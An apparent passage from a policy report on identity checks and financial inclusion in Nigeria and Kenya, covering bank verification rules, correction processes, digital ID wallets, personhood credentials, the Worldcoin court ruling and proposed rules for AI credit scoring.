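FATF's guidance also describes limited accounts in Singapore for people such as those who have committed serious financial crimes. Banks monitor these accounts closely and must have a clear process for reviewing rejections. A woman with a misspelled name seems to have at least as strong a claim to a restricted account as a convicted fraudster.

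The Central Bank of Nigeria's *Addendum to the Revised Regulatory Framework for Bank Verification Number Operations* (2026) helpfully limits the time a BVN linked to a suspicious transaction can spend on a temporary watch-list to 24 hours. During that time, the bank must contact the BVN's owner for an explanation. But the addendum also restricts the BVN database to institutions that the central bank licenses, so other lenders can no longer use it when the NIN register is down unless the central bank makes an exception.

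### Reasons and corrections

Telling applicants which detail failed helps them correct it, but it also helps a thief guess the right one. Suppose somebody has Hassana Bello's name and ID number but not her birth date. There are about 18,000 dates in a 50-year range, and software could try them all quickly if nothing limited the attempts. A lender can reduce this risk by allowing only a few tries and sending the explanation to the phone number on the record instead of showing it to the applicant. If that phone number is wrong, Hassana needs an office where a clerk can compare her face or fingerprint with the record and tell her what it contains.

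The same conflict arises when people need to correct their records. From May 2026, the holder of a BVN may change the phone number on it only once. Legit.ng reports that the new measures are aimed at accounts registered through other people and at SIM-swap scams, in which a criminal takes over a victim's number to receive their bank codes. A permanent limit is a crude way to stop this, because people lose phones and telecoms resell lapsed numbers. If one holder in 20, at random, needs a new number each year, about 9 percent of the 67.8 million holders, or about 6 million people, will need a second change within ten years. A limit of one change a year, made in person with a fingerprint, would block most of the same fraud and still let these people update their numbers.

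None of the research covered here tests whether free corrections or clear reasons reduce false rejections. The argument for them is that people can prove a rejection was false, so it makes sense to let them, and the cost is small if corrections are free only for genuine mistakes. Nigeria's ID commission accepts this in principle but decides for itself which mistakes were its own. It would be fairer to make the commission either show the original enrolment form or waive the fee, because the commission keeps the records and applicants usually do not.

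### How quickly to enforce a new check

The December 2023 circular immediately barred Nigerian banks from opening accounts without an identity number and froze empty accounts that lacked one. Funded accounts without a number remained usable until 1 March 2024. Starting with new accounts was sensible, because a long notice period gives criminals time to open accounts before the rule applies.

Three months was a short deadline for honest customers. Inclusion for All estimated that over 3 million account holders had neither number. About 33,000 of them would have had to enrol each day to meet the deadline, nearly as many as the roughly 37,000 people a day the ID commission has registered nationwide since 2023. Some could have got a BVN from their bank instead. But enrolment firms told Inclusion for All that they needed generators in villages without electricity and could not work beyond a 50-kilometre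 radius. The group asked for a phased introduction.

A telecom or benefits office could improve on a staggered deadline by borrowing a technique from lenders. In Kenya, Tala approved some applicants at random to test whether its model was refusing the right people. Similarly, the office could run a new check for a few months without turning anyone away for failing it, while keeping the old check in place, and then visit a random sample of the people who failed. With 400 visits, it could estimate the share who were genuine to within about 5 percentage points. If most were genuine, it could repair the records before anyone lost a phone line or a pension.

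### Digital ID wallets

A *digital ID wallet* is a phone app that holds digital versions of official papers, each signed electronically by the body that issued it. When a lender asks a trader for proof of age, her phone sends the signed record or, in better designs, only the fact that she is over 18. The lender checks the signature with the issuer's public key, a published code that can confirm signatures but not create them.

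The trader carries the record herself but can't alter it without invalidating the signature, so it is about as hard to forge as source data. The lender doesn't have to query the register at that moment, so an outage need not stop the trader's application, and the agency need not learn where she applied. She also gets back some of the control that a worker has over a payslip.

To enrol in an identity wallet, a person needs a correct entry in the ID register and usually a smartphone. If the register has the wrong birth year, the wallet will too. In low-income countries, 44 percent of women and 28 percent of men have no formal ID, according to Women's World Banking's *Prioritizing Digital ID and Inclusive Payments to Unlock Economic Growth for All* (2025). Inclusion for All found that 60 percent of rural account holders in Nigeria who had access to a phone used a basic one.

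Kenya is issuing a new digital ID, the Maisha Namba, despite objections about data protection. A court halted the rollout in 2023 and 2024, and the halt ended in August 2024. The number of cards had reached 1.7 million by July 2026 (Diarra, 2026, *Kenya’s Maisha Namba Digital ID Reaches 1.7 Million Cards*). That is a small share of Kenya's adults, so any service that required the new ID now would shut out most of its users.

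### Proving personhood without a name

Some services don't need to know who a user is, only that she is a real person who hasn't already signed up. Adler, Hitzig and colleagues (2024), in *Personhood credentials*, propose a credential that proves only this. It relies on the fact that AI cannot yet turn up in person or break modern cryptography. The issuer gives each person only one credential, and nobody can use it to trace her from one website to another.

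In a common design, the issuer first satisfies itself that she is a real person without a credential. Her phone then creates a secret number, and the issuer adds a matching public entry to a list. When she visits a website, the phone calculates

pseudonym = H(secret, website's name)

where H is a hash function, which scrambles its inputs so that nobody can work back to them. The phone also sends a *zero-knowledge proof*, which convinces the website that her secret matches some entry on the list without revealing which one. She always gets the same pseudonym at one website, so she can't open a second account there. At another website she gets a different one, so the two can't compare notes about her, and the issuer can't follow her either.

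This would solve the problem with Mexico's lowest-tier accounts. A bank could open a small account for someone with no documents and still be sure she had only one there. It wouldn't work for larger accounts, because the law requires banks to know their customers' names. It also wouldn't stop a person from selling her credential or lending it to someone who uses it to run AI software, and poor people have the most reason to sell.

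Enrolment is the difficult part, because the issuer has to know that a person has not enrolled before. It could rely on a government ID register, which would exclude anyone missing from that register. Or it could compare each newcomer's face, finger or iris with those of everyone already enrolled. If the chance of a false match in one comparison is f and N people have already enrolled, the chance that the system wrongly matches a newcomer to at least one of them is 1 − (1 − f)^N.

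| People already enrolled | False match once in 10 million comparisons | False match once in a billion comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 10% | 0.1% |
| 10 million | 63% | 1% |
| 100 million | Almost 100% | 10% |

A scanner that works well for unlocking a phone is therefore useless for this job. Irises differ more reliably than faces, which is one reason to use them. Even a very accurate system will refuse some genuine people once enough have joined. They will find it hard to appeal, because a scheme that keeps no names has no other evidence of who they are.

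Adler and colleagues do not require biometrics, and they expect several institutions to issue credentials, so a person refused by one issuer could try another. But if a bank accepts credentials from five issuers, one person could open five accounts, raising their total limit from $380 to $1,900.

### World's iris scans in Kenya

The best-known attempt at such a system is World, formerly Worldcoin, which Sam Altman of OpenAI co-founded. A device called the Orb scans people's irises, and World gives them a digital ID and some cryptocurrency. In Kenya the tokens were worth about $60, according to JURIST's *Kenya High Court halts Worldcoin data processing amid privacy concerns* (2023). That is more than the $50 the Nairobi trader wants to borrow. The government suspended the project in August 2023, and the data protection office said the payment "borders on inducement".

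On 5 May 2025 Kenya's High Court ruled against World in a case brought by the Katiba Institute, a constitutional rights group. According to allAfrica's *Court Orders Worldcoin to Delete Kenyans' Biometric Data*, Justice Roselyne Aburili found that World had not properly assessed the risks to people's data and that consent obtained with cryptocurrency was invalid. She also quashed the earlier approvals. World had collected the data without a valid registration, according to Digital Policy Alert's *High Court in Nairobi ordered Worldcoin to delete biometric data*.

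The judge gave World seven days to delete the data under the data protection commissioner's supervision, according to Kenyans.co.ke's *High Court Declares Worldcoin’s Activities Illegal, Orders Biometric Data Deletion*. Techpoint Africa reports that the commissioner's office later confirmed that World had erased the iris scans and other biometric data from its 2023 enrolment. The Katiba Institute welcomed the outcome.

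The ruling was about how World collected the data, so it does not make personhood credentials illegal in Kenya. An issuer that registered, assessed the risks and did not pay people to sign up might well comply. But the payments solved a practical problem, since people have little reason to get a credential before banks and websites accept it.

In October 2026, World launched identity tools for banks. They combine live face checks with cryptographic credentials, and they verify AI agents as well as people (Singal, 2026, *World brings biometric proof of human to banking and AI agents*). If many banks came to require its credential, World would gain leverage like a national ID agency's without being answerable to voters. Banks that accept such credentials should also accept at least one other kind of proof.

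### Rules for AI credit scoring

Kevin Mutiso of the Kenyan digital lenders' association proposed rules for AI credit scoring in a September 2026 article on allAfrica, and he wants them within a year. Lenders would keep a register of their scoring models, with a named person responsible for each. The companies that sell the models would give lenders error rates for different groups of customers and evidence of bias testing. Borrowers would get clear reasons for an automated refusal, a way to correct their data and a human review on request. They could also take their repayment history to another lender.

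Mutiso would put opaque models that act on their own in a high-risk class and leave out simple scorecards. This would keep costs down for small lenders, but a simple rule, such as requiring the SIM to be in the applicant's own name, can exclude as many people as a complicated one. Mutiso also wants the central bank to lead, so that lenders don't answer to five agencies. Having the central bank lead is reasonable if the data protection office, which has pursued lenders for debt shaming, keeps its powers.

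He writes that Europe's rules on credit scoring took effect on 2 August 2026. That was the original date, but the EU postponed it before he wrote. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that an amendment published in July moved the duties for this class of high-risk system to 2 December 2027, and the Slovenian regulator AKOS gives the same date. He also cites a top fine of 7 percent of global turnover, but the Act reserves that for prohibited uses. The maximum for breaking the high-risk duties is 3 percent.

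The delay weakens his argument that Kenya can copy a finished system. Companies that sell scoring models have 16 more months to produce the documents he wants Kenyan lenders to demand, and Kenya would act before Europe if it met his one-year deadline. Kenya might benefit from copying another part of the amendment, which extends the legal basis for using personal data to detect bias, because a lender can't tell whether its model treats an ethnic group unfairly unless it knows who belongs to that group.

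The European list also leaves a gap for identity checks. It covers AI that judges creditworthiness, but Leaseurope, a leasing trade body, notes that it exempts AI used to detect financial fraud. The Act's protections will apply to Europeans with low credit scores from December 2027, but they may not cover someone whom fraud software mistakes for an impostor, even though her refusal would be easier to prove wrong than one based on a credit score. Mutiso's proposal is better on this point because it asks lenders to explain every automated refusal, which would include a failed identity check.
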